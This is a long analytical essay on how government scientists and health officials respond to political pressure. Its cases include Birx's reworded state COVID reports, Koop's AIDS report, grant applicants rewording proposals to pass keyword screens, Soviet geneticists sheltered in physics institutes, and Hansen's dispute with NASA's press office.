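Money has not repaired all the damage. One researcher told The Politic that when she entered the field around 2010, fewer than ten people in public health were working on gun violence full time. *Information Needs and Data Harmonization* blames the long gap in funding for a "disordered and highly segmented" collection of data that is useful only for narrow studies. Continuity is supposed to be the main benefit of accommodation, but the CDC lost it in gun violence research. The agency kept the rest of its injury programme, though nobody can know whether a few gun studies a year would have put that at risk.

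### Deborah Birx and the governors' reports

Deborah Birx, a physician with about 40 years in federal service, became coordinator of the White House coronavirus task force in early 2020 after turning down a role several times. Most of what is known about her bargaining there comes from her own testimony in *Interview of Deborah Birx* (House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2021). She gave it after Trump had left office, when she had an obvious interest in showing that she had resisted.

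From late June 2020 Birx and three colleagues wrote a weekly report for every state, with local data and, from the second week, recommendations. Officials later began asking for changes. By late autumn she was receiving a list on Monday mornings and had to argue against each item, knowing that a report would not go out until the dispute was settled. She estimated that the lists concerned three or four states and that she defeated about three-quarters of the changes. She accepted the rest, including some she disagreed with. Axios' *Birx says Trump officials pushed to weaken COVID reports* (2022) summarised this by saying that changes were made about 25% of the time, which makes the concession sound larger than it was.

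The reviewers objected mainly to advice to close bars, indoor restaurants and gyms. Birx noticed that they were reading the reports rather than searching them for particular words, so she began moving contested advice "into the second part of a sentence" and told her colleagues to do the same. One item that went through unchanged, in the Georgia report of January 17, 2021, starts with places where people can't keep masks on and names bars, dining and gyms only afterwards.

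Her method failed for a time in South Dakota. In early August the team's report advised the state to require masks in indoor public places. By September 6 South Dakota had the second-highest case rate in the country, but the team had softened the advice to promoting face coverings, on instructions from an official she did not name. A week later it recommended masks only on campuses and in tribal nations. By November the team was giving direct advice again, placed less conspicuously in second sentences.

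Governor Kristi Noem had not followed the August advice, and Birx did not believe she followed the November version, so the deletions may not have changed state policy. But state health officials and regional emergency managers also received the reports, and they could not tell that the advice had become milder for political reasons while the outbreak was getting worse.

Birx argues that the reports were worth the compromises because they came from the White House. Governors facing Republican legislatures could cite them when introducing mask mandates or limiting indoor gatherings, and no outside scientist could have given them that political cover. Her argument is plausible but would be more convincing with a named governor and a dated mandate. She also says that states following the recommendations had fewer deaths, but those states may have differed in other ways or taken the same measures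 without the reports.

Birx's access had a clearer effect on testing guidance. In August 2020 the CDC published guidance that gave lower priority to testing people without symptoms, a change she believed was meant to reduce testing. She, the CDC's director Robert Redfield and their colleague Henry Walke wrote a replacement and posted it two weeks later. A critic outside the government could not have replaced the guidance.

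Critics of Birx argued that her presence lent credibility to false claims. Trump attributed the rise in cases to testing, while she told governors in her reports that a rising share of positive tests meant the virus was spreading. She asked the White House to publish the reports, and it refused. The Center for Public Integrity described her travelling the country and privately urging governors to take more precautions while the reports stayed secret. The public therefore saw a respected doctor working for the president without knowing how far her written advice differed from his statements.

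She did contradict Trump at times. In August she told CNN that the virus was "extraordinarily widespread", and he then phoned her for what she called an uncomfortable conversation. She came to believe that someone was keeping her off national television, and gave many more local interviews instead.

Birx refused to attend meetings with Scott Atlas, another White House adviser, who by her account wanted to let the coronavirus spread among people at low risk. She explained in the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Excerpts from Transcribed Interview with Dr. Deborah Birx* that debating him would make his views look legitimate. By the same reasoning, her working for Trump could make his views look legitimate. But her boycott also left Atlas to make his case without her, which is the usual argument for staying involved.

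Conservatives have attacked her for the opposite reason. Emmons's *Dr. Deborah Birx admits being deceitful when recommending Covid strategies to Trump* quotes Birx's book on how she concealed her "true intention" when proposing early restrictions. The article appeared on a partisan website, but its objection deserves an answer. Birx preserved the advice for governors by moving a sentence, but this relied on her superiors not noticing what they had approved. A president is entitled to decide that his government won't recommend closing bars. Birx could have respected that decision and kept her integrity by refusing to put her name to an edited report, though she might then have had no reports to send.

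The White House controlled distribution of the reports. In mid-December, during one of the worst periods of the pandemic, it stopped sending them automatically and made states ask for them each week. Birx said that concern about this led the health department to publish similar data for everyone. The public version probably did more for openness than any of the hidden sentences.

### C. Everett Koop on AIDS and abortion

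C. Everett Koop, a children's surgeon and evangelical Christian, was well known for opposing abortion when Ronald Reagan chose him as surgeon general, the government's chief spokesman on public health. Reagan had read two of Koop's books and hoped the appointment would please anti-abortion voters, according to Christianity Today's *The Embattled Career of Dr. Koop*.

Koop began by complying. The National Library of Medicine's *AIDS, the Surgeon General, and the Politics of Public Health* describes how his superiors kept him away from AIDS for four years by leaving him off the department's AIDS task force and telling journalists not to ask him about the disease. By 1985 doctors had reported nearly 12,000 cases in the United States, and almost half of those patients had died. Anyone who cites Koop as a model of patience has to weigh his later influence against the silence that was part of gaining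 it. It is hard to say whether protesting in 1983 would have achieved anything except his dismissal.

In February 1986 Reagan asked Koop for a report on AIDS. Koop consulted groups ranging from Christian fundamentalists to the National Coalition of Black Lesbians and Gays, then wrote the text himself at home with a few trusted advisers. He expected Reagan's domestic policy staff to remove information about condoms if they had time to study the report, so he gave them numbered copies at a meeting and collected the copies at the end, saying he wanted to prevent leaks. They asked for no further revisions, and he released the report that October. It explained in plain language how the virus spread and how condoms could help prevent infection. Members of Congress, health organisations and parent-teacher associations eventually distributed 20 million copies.

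The evidence that Koop changed the debate about AIDS is better than the evidence that he prevented cases. His former opponents praised his report, his former allies were angry about it, and calls for mandatory testing and quarantine became less common. The report had projected 270,000 cases by 1991, and the total came to 206,000. The library treats the gap as a measure of how well his campaign worked, but the projection may have been too high, and other people were also teaching the public about AIDS.

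The tactic of using numbered copies worked once. In 1987 the CDC planned to mail a leaflet on AIDS to every household, but the White House Domestic Policy Council delayed approving it. *AIDS Education* (1988), an audit by the General Accounting Office, found that the CDC abandoned the plan in July and spent the plan's $20 million on other AIDS education. Congress had said in a nonbinding report that it wanted the mailing. That December it passed a law requiring the mailing by June 30, 1988.

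Koop said the law also exempted the contents from clearance outside the health department. "We took them at their word," he told reporters, according to Associated Press' *AIDS Advice for Every U.S. Household* (1988). A shortened version of his report went to 107 million homes. A Gallup poll described in Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) found that a third of its readers thought they had learned a great deal or quite a lot, while 65% said little or nothing.

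Reagan's other request put more direct pressure on Koop's integrity. In July 1987 the president directed him to report on how abortion affects women's health. Koop suspected the aim was political and tried to talk Reagan out of it. Koop (1989) recounts reading 225 articles on the mental health effects and deciding that perhaps one was scientifically valid. He thought the others reflected their authors' views on abortion. Six statisticians reviewed the same articles and agreed with him.

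After 17 drafts, Koop sent Reagan a letter instead of the report. He wrote that the evidence could not support "the preconceived notions of those pro-life or those pro-choice". He recalled that within minutes of his delivering the letter, the news was out and the Associated Press had wrongly reported that he had found no evidence of harm. Opponents of abortion called him a traitor. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Reproduction and Family Health*, the episode made him unacceptable to many conservatives as a candidate for health secretary, a job he had wanted. He left a month before his term ended.

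A government can leave out evidence by choosing the question, without editing the answer. Koop refused to report a harm he couldn't demonstrate, even though he opposed abortion and the finding would have helped his own side. But he had accepted a narrow question. He told Congress that his assignment concerned effects weeks or years later, not the safety of the procedure. A House committee report from late 1989, covered in the Christian Science Monitor's *White House Downplays Safety of Abortions, Report Says*, argued that more than 90% of US abortions were much safer than pregnancy and childbirth. Koop's letter did not include that comparison.

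### Control over the text

Koop had more control over what he published than Birx did, partly because of his circumstances. He had months to write one report, while she had 50 due every week. His reputation among conservatives also made it awkward for Reagan's staff to overrule him. Of his two methods, the 1987 law was more reliable, because it would have protected the leaflet even if the White House had objected to every page. Collecting the copies worked only if nobody asked for more time. An adviser who expects interference should try to get her right to publish in writing before she starts work, while the government still needs her to accept the role.

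The CDC's problem came earlier, because officials who never commission a study have no text to defend. The CDC also gave up more than Congress had asked for, while Birx gave up less than was demanded of her. She received lists, so she could dispute each item and learn that most of the demands would be dropped. CDC officials had to guess what Congress would accept, and they guessed cautiously for two decades. This is a good reason to get a hostile official to state his demand precisely, though he may then ask for more than he otherwise would have.

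### Warning signs of anticipatory compliance

These signs are easier to see from outside an organisation, so it may help to have someone independent look for them.

- **Staff describe a rule more broadly than its text.** People called the Dickey Amendment a ban on research when it restricted advocacy. Anyone enforcing a restriction should be able to produce the sentence it comes from.
- **Nobody admits to having made the rule.** In 2017 news organisations reported that CDC officials had barred seven words and phrases from budget documents. *What’s coming for health science and policy in 2018?* notes that the CDC and its parent department denied any ban. Whatever the truth, staff who avoid words on the strength of a rumour have nobody to appeal to.
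- **Reviewers have stopped finding anything to delete.** They may have become more tolerant, but it is more likely that authors are removing the material first. Comparing early drafts with the versions sent for review would settle it.
- **The government relaxes a restriction and nothing changes.** If permission arrives and nobody submits a proposal, fear or a lack of money is now doing the work of the rule.
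- **No one keeps a list of what the organisation has given up.** A cancelled study leaves a record, but a study that a manager talked someone out of proposing usually doesn't. A dated note of each abandoned project, with the reason and the name of whoever asked, would let a later director see how much of the retreat the government had actually demanded.

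## Changing the wording to protect the work

A researcher may be able to keep a project without fighting for it in public by describing it differently. Austin Becker of the University of Rhode Island studies how ports can withstand storms and floods. During the first Trump administration he stopped using the phrase "climate change", although climate change motivated his research. "Everything that was 'climate' just became 'coastal resilience,'" he told Grist, an environmental news outlet. He has kept the new label since.

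Reframing research seems to require little sacrifice, because the researcher keeps her job and grant without altering a finding. Whether it works depends on how the government checks proposals.

### How rewording gets past a screen

Agencies handle too many proposals for political appointees to read them all, so they use software to flag any that contain a term on a list, whatever the sentence means. A program director at NIH described the result in Government Executive's *‘Highly problematic for a thousand reasons’* (2026). If the software flags the phrase "diverse perspectives", staff must justify the word "diverse" in writing, or the researcher must change the phrase to something like "various perspectives", which doesn't alter the research.

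Synonyms do little to hide a proposal's purpose from someone who reads the whole thing. NOTUS's *‘Graveyard for Grants’* reports that senior NIH officials hold some grants for weeks or months after peer reviewers have approved them and staff have screened them for red-flag words. The grants NOTUS saw concerned subjects such as maternal health and contraceptive use.

Suppose software stops a share *s* of the proposals on some topic, and officials then reject a share *r* of the rest. A proposal's chance of getting through both is

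(1 − *s*)(1 − *r*).

Rewording can bring *s* close to zero but doesn't change *r*. Suppose the software would stop 80% of proposals and officials would reject 10% of the rest. Rewording would then raise the chance of success from 18% to 90%. If officials would reject 90% of the rest, it would raise the chance from 2% to 10%. Climate research at NSF may be closer to the first case. Trent Ford, the Illinois state climatologist, told Grist that grants obviously about the effects of climate change get through "with no problem" if they never name it.

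Checking for meaning is also getting easier, because a language model can often recognise a topic from its synonyms. Staff from DOGE, the cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk, searched grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities for keywords, and also gave grant descriptions to ChatGPT and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. US keywords, a website that collects the government's word lists, reproduces the prompt from court documents. A federal court has since declared the mass termination of those grants unlawful, but other agencies could use the same technique on new applications.

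### Lists that nobody admits to writing

The Agriculture Department's list of banned terms is among the best documented. In March 2025, managers at its research service told staff not to submit agreements or contracts containing any of more than 100 words and phrases. About a third related directly to climate change. The leaked text includes "global warming" and "carbon sequestration", but also "ethanol", "runoff" and "safe drinking water", which are ordinary subjects for an agency that serves farmers. Ethan Roberts, a union president at one of its laboratories, told Grist that the union's answer was to try to publish without using the terms. Staff across the agency replaced "climate change" with "elevated temperatures", "extreme weather" and "soil health".

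These substitutes are not really synonyms. "Elevated temperatures" could refer to one hot summer, and "soil health" is a different subject.

NIH staff have to infer their list of terms from the words that get flagged. By June 2026 the journal *Nature* had obtained 235 terms, according to US keywords. An application containing any of them counts as "not clean", and the officer in charge must renegotiate its "language or scope" or scrap it. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, denies that a list exists. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Characterizing Coerced Word Removal from NIH Grants in Fiscal Year 2026* quotes him telling one of his own program officers that anyone telling staff to remove words was acting against his orders. The White House likewise said it had not created a list and was leaving agencies to interpret the president's executive orders, according to NPR's *Scientists worry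 about free speech rights under Trump administration*.

Secrecy encourages researchers to remove too much. *GrantCheck* (Shi, Oztekin and colleagues, 2025) describes software from the University of Massachusetts medical school that searches a draft for 238 sensitive terms and uses a language model to suggest replacements. Most of the terms came from a Senate document, but the school added others, including "vaccine hesitancy", after reports of cancelled grants. In a test on five documents, the software found 73% of the listed terms. A university using it may therefore delete words no official would have objected to and still miss some that would draw objections.

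*Fact Check, Part 3*, a post by 27unihted in a series on political interference at NIH, instead advises applicants to submit the work "as the science dictates" and renegotiate afterwards if they need to. That could delay a grant, which matters to a laboratory about to run out of money, but it makes the agency name the words it objects to.

### How far the language has moved

Grist found that the number of NSF grants mentioning "climate change" in their titles or abstracts fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025. That is an 83% fall, but Grist reports 77%. It may have measured from 2021, as one of its charts does, which would put the 2021 count at about 640, but the article doesn't confirm this.

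NSF's overall cutbacks explain little of the fall in climate grants. If those grants had dropped by the same 20% as new NSF grants in general, about 711 would have remained. It is harder to tell how many of the missing grants went to the same research under another name, and how many went to other subjects or were never made. Grist found that "extreme weather" became more common as "climate change" declined, which suggests that some researchers were rewording. But we can't tell from phrase counts whether a new weather grant replaced a missing climate grant.

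The habit predates this administration. NPR (2017) found a sharp drop in "climate change" in NSF grant summaries during Trump's first year in office, and slight increases in "extreme weather" and "environmental change". Even scientists who were avoiding the phrase told NPR they had seen no direct political interference in who won funding. In 2025, some scientists did see such interference. Ford's team had applied to NSF in late 2024 to study how climate conditions could affect Midwestern farming, and its proposal mentioned talking to a diverse group of farmers. NSF asked the team to remove that line and confirm it would talk to "all American farmers". The team agreed, and NSF approved the grant in April.

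Surveys can show whether people are rewording on purpose. Researchers at Arizona State University surveyed a panel of academic scientists and received 280 responses from 131 universities. Their article, republished by Techdirt as *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, reports that over half had "reviewed or adjusted" key words in proposals since January 2025 for fear of the consequences. Almost half had reframed research topics, and more than a third had abandoned plans for at least one topic. A summary from SciOPS, the survey programme, says that 55% had edited key words. The difference matters a little, because someone who reviewed key words may not have changed them. The margin of sampling error is about six percentage points.

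*The Chilling Effect* surveyed 82 of the researchers whose work was on the 2003 list of NIH grants that politicians had questioned. Of these, 51% said they now removed "red flag" words from their applications, another 7% had reframed their studies, and 17% had dropped some. The surveys asked different questions, but a broad sample of scientists in 2025 reported at least as much self-censorship as people whom Congress had singled out two decades earlier.

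### The sudden drop in November 2024

The largest study of NIH language checked 17,701 newly awarded grants for words on lists published in news reports, ranging from "climate change" to "women". BMJ Group, whose journal published the study, says the rate fell from 11.11 words per 1,000 in October 2024 to 5.42 in November, a drop of 51%. The timing is puzzling because Trump won the election that November but did not take office until January.

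Researchers and officials may have been anticipating him. *More advance compliance with anti diversity forces from the NIH* (drugmonkey, 2025), a post on a pseudonymous science blog, points to a funding call that NIH reissued with altered language about diversity. The new version came out on November 8, three days after the vote, so staff had probably begun revising it earlier. But it could not have affected grants awarded the same month. Applicants usually wait many months for a decision, so most of the November abstracts must have been written before anyone knew who had won. Some applicants could have edited theirs at the last minute, though it is hard to believe that enough did to halve the rate.

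A change in which grants NIH happened to award seems more likely. The government's financial year starts in October, and a few large programmes for training minority scientists could raise the rate for one month. The study also found that the rate fell by only 25% between January 2024 and June 2025, which suggests that October was unusual. If October had been a normal month, a 25% fall would have left the rate at about 8.3, well above November's level. If the rate had stayed near 5.4, it must have started at about 7.2, and October was a spike. Either way, the halving overstates the lasting change.

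The study has better evidence of deliberate rewording. It compared 1,967 grants that appeared in both 2024 and 2025, so the mix of projects was the same in both years. Researchers or officials deleted the listed words from these abstracts at ten times the rate of other words. Jeremy Berg, writing for the Stand Up for Science Foundation, compared the titles of renewed grants, which normally stay the same. He found 777 awards whose titles had changed. Some changes only corrected typos, but others removed very specific words.

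### Whether the research changed too

If researchers reword only their grant applications, the resulting papers should read as they would have without the rewording. *Strategic decoupling between grant and publication language in AI and cancer research* (Wang and Sun, 2026) matched 400 grant abstracts from the United States and China with papers from those grants. A language model scored each text from 1 to 10 for "macro-narrative", meaning talk of national priorities and grand promises, and separately for technical reasoning. Two human raters scored a fifth of the pairs and broadly agreed with the model.

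The language was much less grand in papers than in grants. The difference was large in artificial intelligence, where grants in both countries promised a lot, and moderate in cancer immunology. Wang and Sun conclude that scientists write what funders want to hear and then protect the research itself.

This is encouraging but weak evidence about banned words. The grants date from 2018 to 2024, before the current screening, and the study measured added hype instead of removed terms. A sentence about national needs that was added to a proposal is easy to leave out of the paper, but removing a population from the proposal may mean never recruiting those people. Wang and Sun used only the most cited paper from each grant, and their sample excluded projects that produced no paper. Journals also expect technical prose, so papers would probably sound less promotional than proposals even if the funder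 had changed the whole research question. The proposal and the paper would then both describe the changed question, so comparing them would not reveal the change.

Checking properly whether new wording changed the research would require the first drafts, which researchers rarely publish, so interviews are the next best evidence. Most of the scientists in *The Chilling Effect* called their changes cosmetic. One said, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". But a few said that program officers' advice had gone further, and one admitted that following it honestly meant "doing a different project". Another gave up plans to study single people with minority sexual preferences and studied married heterosexual couples instead, which changed the research itself.

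Roberts gave Grist a less obvious example from plant science. A researcher interested in how weather affects soybean disease can write that the disease behaves in certain ways under certain conditions, instead of writing that the conditions cause that behavior. Roberts described this as "just changing the focus". The experiment may well be identical, but the new wording describes the disease without making a claim about causes, and a farmer who wants to know what a warmer decade will do to her crop needs the causal claim.

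### Soviet geneticists among the physicists

The Soviet Union was the most extreme test of reframing, because its government banned a whole science. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, denied that genes exist and taught that plants could pass on traits acquired from their surroundings. In August 1948 he told the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Stalin had edited it himself. Officials closed genetics laboratories, dismissed their staff and withdrew textbooks. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, had already died in prison in 1943.

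Geneticists needed an employer Lysenko could not control as well as new vocabulary, because his allies could recognise genetics under any name. The physicists building nuclear weapons were protected from him, and they had a real reason to study heredity because radiation causes mutations. A geneticist working for them could truthfully call her work radiation biology or biophysics.

Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky ran a laboratory in Germany during the war. The Soviet authorities arrested him in 1945 and sent him to a labour camp, where he nearly died. In 1947 they moved him to a secret laboratory in the Urals to study how radiation affects living things. He was still a prisoner, but he was working in biology while free colleagues were losing their posts.

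Most of the others had to wait until after Stalin's death in 1953, when physicists and chemists started to take them in openly. Iosif Rapoport, who had discovered that certain chemicals cause mutations, refused to renounce genetics after 1948, lost his post and his party membership, and spent years in geological work. Nikolai Dubinin, another prominent geneticist, meanwhile studied birds. Dubinin set up a radiation genetics laboratory in the Institute of Biophysics in 1956. The next year Nikolai Semenov, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, brought Rapoport into his Institute of Chemical Physics, where Rapoport returned to studying chemical mutation. In 1958 Igor Kurchatov, head of the atomic bomb project, opened a radiobiology department at his own institute and hired geneticists for it.

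Labels still mattered in these years. In 1957 Dubinin also became the first director of a new institute in Novosibirsk that had "genetics" in its name. Nikita Khrushchev, who admired Lysenko, complained about the appointment, and Dubinin lost the directorship. The institute survived under Dmitri Belyaev, whose breeding experiment with foxes could pass for research on fur farming and animal physiology.

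When Khrushchev fell in 1964 and Lysenko lost his institute the following year, Soviet genetics still had trained people and working laboratories. Kurchatov's department later became the Institute of Molecular Genetics. The shelter succeeded in preserving the field, and the geneticists who used it did not have to falsify their results. But while they could study mutation in bacteria at a physics institute, they could not tell the agriculture ministry that its seed policy was wrong, so they had little influence on farming, where Lysenko's methods did the most damage.

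The shelter also depended on a few protectors, and it helped people whose work could plausibly concern radiation or chemistry. A specialist in wheat breeding or human heredity had much less to offer a bomb project. Histories of the period focus on the geneticists who came back and give less attention to those who changed fields in 1948 and never returned.

### Test-ban scientists and nuclear deterrence

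American scientists who opposed nuclear testing faced a milder government, but their reframing changed more of what they asked for. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. He argued that radioactive fallout would cause cancers and birth defects, and he saw a test ban as a first step towards disarmament. Officials treated him as a security problem. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee summoned him and demanded the names of people who had helped collect the signatures, but he refused to give them.

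President Eisenhower's science advisers made a different argument for a test ban. Many of them had worked on nuclear weapons, and they accepted deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. In the spring of 1958 they advised him that a halt to testing would favour the United States because it was ahead in weapons design. They also thought inspectors could detect most violations. Their advice led Eisenhower to propose technical talks with the Soviet Union, which opened in Geneva that summer. By the end of the year the three nuclear powers had stopped testing.

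Because the advisers had made their case on security grounds, they had to keep winning the argument on those grounds. Edward Teller, the physicist who led the scientific opposition, and his allies argued that the Soviet Union could hide underground tests, for instance by setting off bombs in large caverns that would muffle the shock. Fallout was irrelevant to this dispute, since a fully contained underground explosion produces almost none. The halt ended in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The US military chiefs supported it on condition that the government kept up a vigorous underground programme, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

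The historian Paul Rubinson, in *Redefining Science* (2016), presents this as a concession scientists had to make to be heard. On his account, scientists could advise on a treaty if they accepted nuclear weapons as the basis of national security, while those who objected on moral grounds were left out of the serious debate. The treaty greatly reduced the fallout that most of the public had feared, but it did little for disarmament, and the bargain with the military made a complete ban harder to argue for later.

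Rubinson explains who got a hearing, but the advisers may not have been reframing anything. Many sincerely believed in deterrence, and Eisenhower's staff may have picked them for that reason. Pauling's influence is also easy to underrate. Public alarm about fallout gave both Eisenhower and Kennedy a reason to want a treaty, and campaigners outside government had done a lot to create that alarm. The advisers might have achieved much less if nobody had been making the moral case.

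An adviser who adopts a government's goal to be heard will have to make recommendations that serve it. Researchers who present AI "safety" as "security" may face the same problem when a safety measure gives the government no advantage over a rival.

### When new words don't help

A label that helps a project under one government can get it cut under the next. An Agriculture Department scientist told Grist that DOGE had eliminated every project marked "CC", for climate change. One was an effort to grow plants without soil, which the scientist said had nothing to do with climate and carried the label only to "satisfy the previous Biden administration". Ford's line about diverse farmers had a similar history, since the application had required such language four months before it became a liability. Where a label is optional, a plain description of the experiment is likely to last longer than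 the current government's preferred terms, including "Super Intelligence", which federal agencies have had to use in place of "artificial intelligence" since September 2026.

Some subjects have no acceptable synonym. Shi and colleagues explain that when GrantCheck's language model suggests wording that contains a flagged term, the software withholds the suggestion and returns "No safe alternative found". Arghavan Salles, a surgeon at Stanford, has studied gender equity and sexual harassment in medicine for more than 15 years. In the ACLU's *Researchers Challenge NIH Screening of Grants for Disfavored Viewpoints* (2026), which announced a class action lawsuit, she says she can no longer describe her research accurately. A study of harassment that never mentions harassment would be very hard to explain to a reviewer or a participant. Grist counted no remaining mentions of "DEI" in NSF grants,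 while "climate change", which has more substitutes, still appeared in 148.

Rewording also doesn't help when officials object to the purpose of the research. Manusights' *The one word NIH wants out of your grant* summarises a report in *Nature* that NIH has begun rejecting applications whose "primary function" is to inform policymakers. The agency is also sending some grants back to its program officers with a note to remove the word "policy". A scientist can delete the word, but if her study exists to help a legislature choose between two laws, she has to hide or abandon that purpose. Most safety research is also meant to inform policymakers.

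Even successful rewording makes work harder for everyone else in the field. Researchers in *The Chilling Effect* complained that vague abstracts made it harder to find the newest work in NIH's public database. Michael Dietze, a climate scientist at Boston University, told NPR he worried that people using different terms would stop meeting and working together, and would "lose that community". A keyword search would also give a later government the wrong figure for how much climate research the country had paid for in 2025.

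### A test for drift

A researcher can check whether new wording has changed her work by asking whether the study would still answer the original question and whether she would still publish the answer. For this test to work, she should write down the question and the result her funder would least like to see before she edits anything. If the revised study could no longer produce that result, the research has changed.

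| Original question | What changed | Would the study still answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| How could climate conditions affect Midwestern farming? | "Diverse" farmers became "all American farmers" | Yes, unless the team also stops recruiting the farmers it had in mind |
| How do weather conditions affect soybean disease? | The proposal describes the disease under certain conditions | Only if the paper still says what causes the change |
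| What affects the sexual health of single people with minority preferences? | The study covers married heterosexual couples | No |
| How do chemicals cause mutations? | A geneticist works in an institute of chemical physics | Yes |
| How can the world get rid of nuclear weapons? | Advisers ask whether a test ban preserves the US lead | No, though the new question led to a treaty |

As the last row shows, drift isn't always a mistake. A researcher might reasonably accept a smaller question because a government will act on the answer. But she should recognize that she has made that trade, and she shouldn't tell colleagues that only the wording has changed.

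Researchers need to compare the final wording with the first version of the proposal, because small edits add up. They are also poor judges of their own text, because they remember what they meant. A colleague who has never seen the original could read the final version and write down the question she thinks the research is meant to answer. If it doesn't match the original question, other readers will probably misunderstand the proposal too.

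That check also helps researchers stay honest with their funder. Ford told Grist that leaving out the name of the thing he studies "feels dirty". He still uses the term when avoiding it would look too obvious to a reviewer. He states in his proposals what his team will measure, so an official who reads one can see what the government is paying for. But if a proposal described one experiment and the team planned another, taxpayers would be funding work that their representatives never had a chance to refuse, and a scientist caught doing this would give the government a fair reason to distrust the rest of her field.

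Publication is the last chance to correct wording that was softened to get funding. The words in a grant application mainly affect whether the project gets money, but other scientists and regulators rely on the paper. A researcher who wrote "elevated temperatures" to get her application through a screen can write "climate change" in the paper, where it is accurate. If she keeps the softer phrase because she is worried about her next application, the government has influenced the published record without asking her to change a result.

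## Dissenting openly while still employed

Unlike rewording, open dissent makes a disagreement public. James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, dissented openly in 2006 and kept his job. EPA staff did the same in 2025, and the agency fired some of them.

### James Hansen and NASA's press office

Hansen directed the Goddard Institute for Space Studies, a NASA climate laboratory in New York. On December 6, 2005, he told a scientific meeting in San Francisco that warming of two or three degrees would raise sea level by about 25 metres, and that slower growth in greenhouse gas emissions could prevent this. He said he was speaking for himself. The same day, his institute posted data showing that 2005 was the warmest year in a century, and the Washington Post and ABC News soon covered the data.

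The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008) describes what happened next. On December 15 two senior press officials, David Mould and Dean Acosta, phoned the institute's press coordinator and said that headquarters must approve every interview and every item on the institute's website, and must be told about every speech. Headquarters also ordered the temperature data off the site, then allowed it back a day later.

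A National Public Radio programme had already asked to interview Hansen. George Deutsch, a 24-year-old press officer in his first government job, offered Hansen's managers instead and told the producers that the managers were interested. One manager later told investigators she had refused, and the other had not wanted to do the interview either. Another press officer warned of "dire consequences" if Hansen gave the interview.

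In January 2006 Hansen took his complaint to the New York Times. Deutsch resigned the next month, but only after a blogger discovered that he had not finished the degree he claimed, so his departure is poor evidence that NASA was punishing censorship.

Later that year NASA adopted a rule that employees may speak to the media about their work but must tell a supervisor and coordinate with the press office, beforehand if possible. On paper this was stricter than the old policy. Since 1991 NASA had promised journalists direct access to the officials they wanted to interview, and it had not required Hansen to notify anyone. The press office had been enforcing unwritten procedures that contradicted the written ones. The new rule gave scientists a recent, public commitment from NASA's leaders that any of them could cite.

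In June 2008, the inspector general found that the headquarters press office had "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" climate science in its dealings with the media from late 2004 to early 2006. Fourteen senators had asked for the investigation, which included interviews with 59 witnesses. In one case, a scientist proposed a news release saying that the 2005 ozone hole was the fifth largest on record. The press office rewrote it to open by saying the hole was smaller than in previous years. Nobody told the scientist, who then had to explain to reporters why it was smaller.

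But the inspector general found no credible evidence that NASA's leaders or the White House had ordered any of this. The research had continued freely, and none of 287 authors surveyed at four NASA centres reported suppression. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, said after the report that Mould had his "full confidence", according to SpaceNews.

### What protected Hansen

Hansen headed a laboratory and was one of the best-known climate scientists in the world, so firing him would probably have attracted more attention than anything he had said. The radio producers would accept nobody else from NASA. He gave about 20 interviews between December 2005 and February 2006, eventually including one with National Public Radio, so the restrictions largely failed even while in force.

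Hansen's superiors also backed him. Edward Weiler, who ran the NASA centre that included the institute, told him he supported the interviews and advised him to discuss science, not policy. With that support, the centre's press staff declined to monitor Hansen beyond reporting his media appearances.

Hansen worried that NASA would punish his institute through its budget. The inspector general found no sign of that, and the institute's spending rose from $7.5 million in 2003 to $11.8 million in 2006.

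The best proof of interference came from the head of the centre's press office, who on December 20 wrote down the instructions Mould and Acosta had given by phone and emailed them a copy to confirm. Neither replied. Both later said they had never received the message, and Mould suggested that somebody had retyped it. Investigators examined Acosta's computer and found that the email had arrived, and that he or someone using his equipment had read it and forwarded it to a colleague. They could not prove the same for Mould, because NASA's servers kept messages for only a short time.

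Less prominent scientists had little of this protection. One researcher, expecting trouble, played down climate change in a draft release about shrinking Arctic sea ice. Deutsch still returned it with phrases such as "but this is not certain" added after the scientific statements. A senior scientist helped restore the text, but by then NASA had missed its deadline for the release. In March 2006, weeks after Hansen went public, a colleague at his institute settled for a web posting after a press officer said that seeking a news release was a "waste of time". ProPublica's *NASA Report Confirms Science Distortion* quotes the finding that some scientists "simply gave up".

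Deutsch was junior too, and he needed written proof as much as anyone. When the radio refusal became a scandal, his superiors implied that he had acted alone. The inspector general believed Deutsch when he said he had followed orders, partly because his emails from the time supported this.

### Five letters in 2025

In the summer of 2025, staff at five US agencies published letters of dissent. Scientific American's *EPA Fires ‘Dissent’ Statement Signers* reports hundreds of signers at NIH, NASA, NSF and the EPA. Staff at FEMA, the disaster relief agency, published their letter in August.

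Published counts of signers differ because they cover different people. At the EPA, Senator Van Hollen's office (2026) counts about 270 current and former staff, while *EPA Employees Challenge Firings for Signing Dissent Letter* (2025), by Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), counts about 160 employees who signed publicly. PEER represents some of the fired staff. At FEMA, Eos (2025) reported 182 current and former staff on the day of publication, with 36 signers on leave by the following evening. The Associated Press's *FEMA workers who sounded alarm over nation’s disaster preparedness reinstated after 8 months* (2026) counts over 190 signers and says the 14 current employees who gave their names went on leave. The two leave figures conflict, and the lower one comes from later reporting, when the agency was reinstating those workers.

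| Agency | Signers | What they objected to | Punishment | Later reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Hundreds across NIH, NASA, NSF and the EPA | Political interference in research, including cancelled grants | One person on paid leave for about six months | Reinstated |
| NASA | In the same total | Cuts to research and staff, and risks to safety | None | None needed |
| NSF | In the same total | Cancelled grants and cuts to budget and staff | None | None needed |
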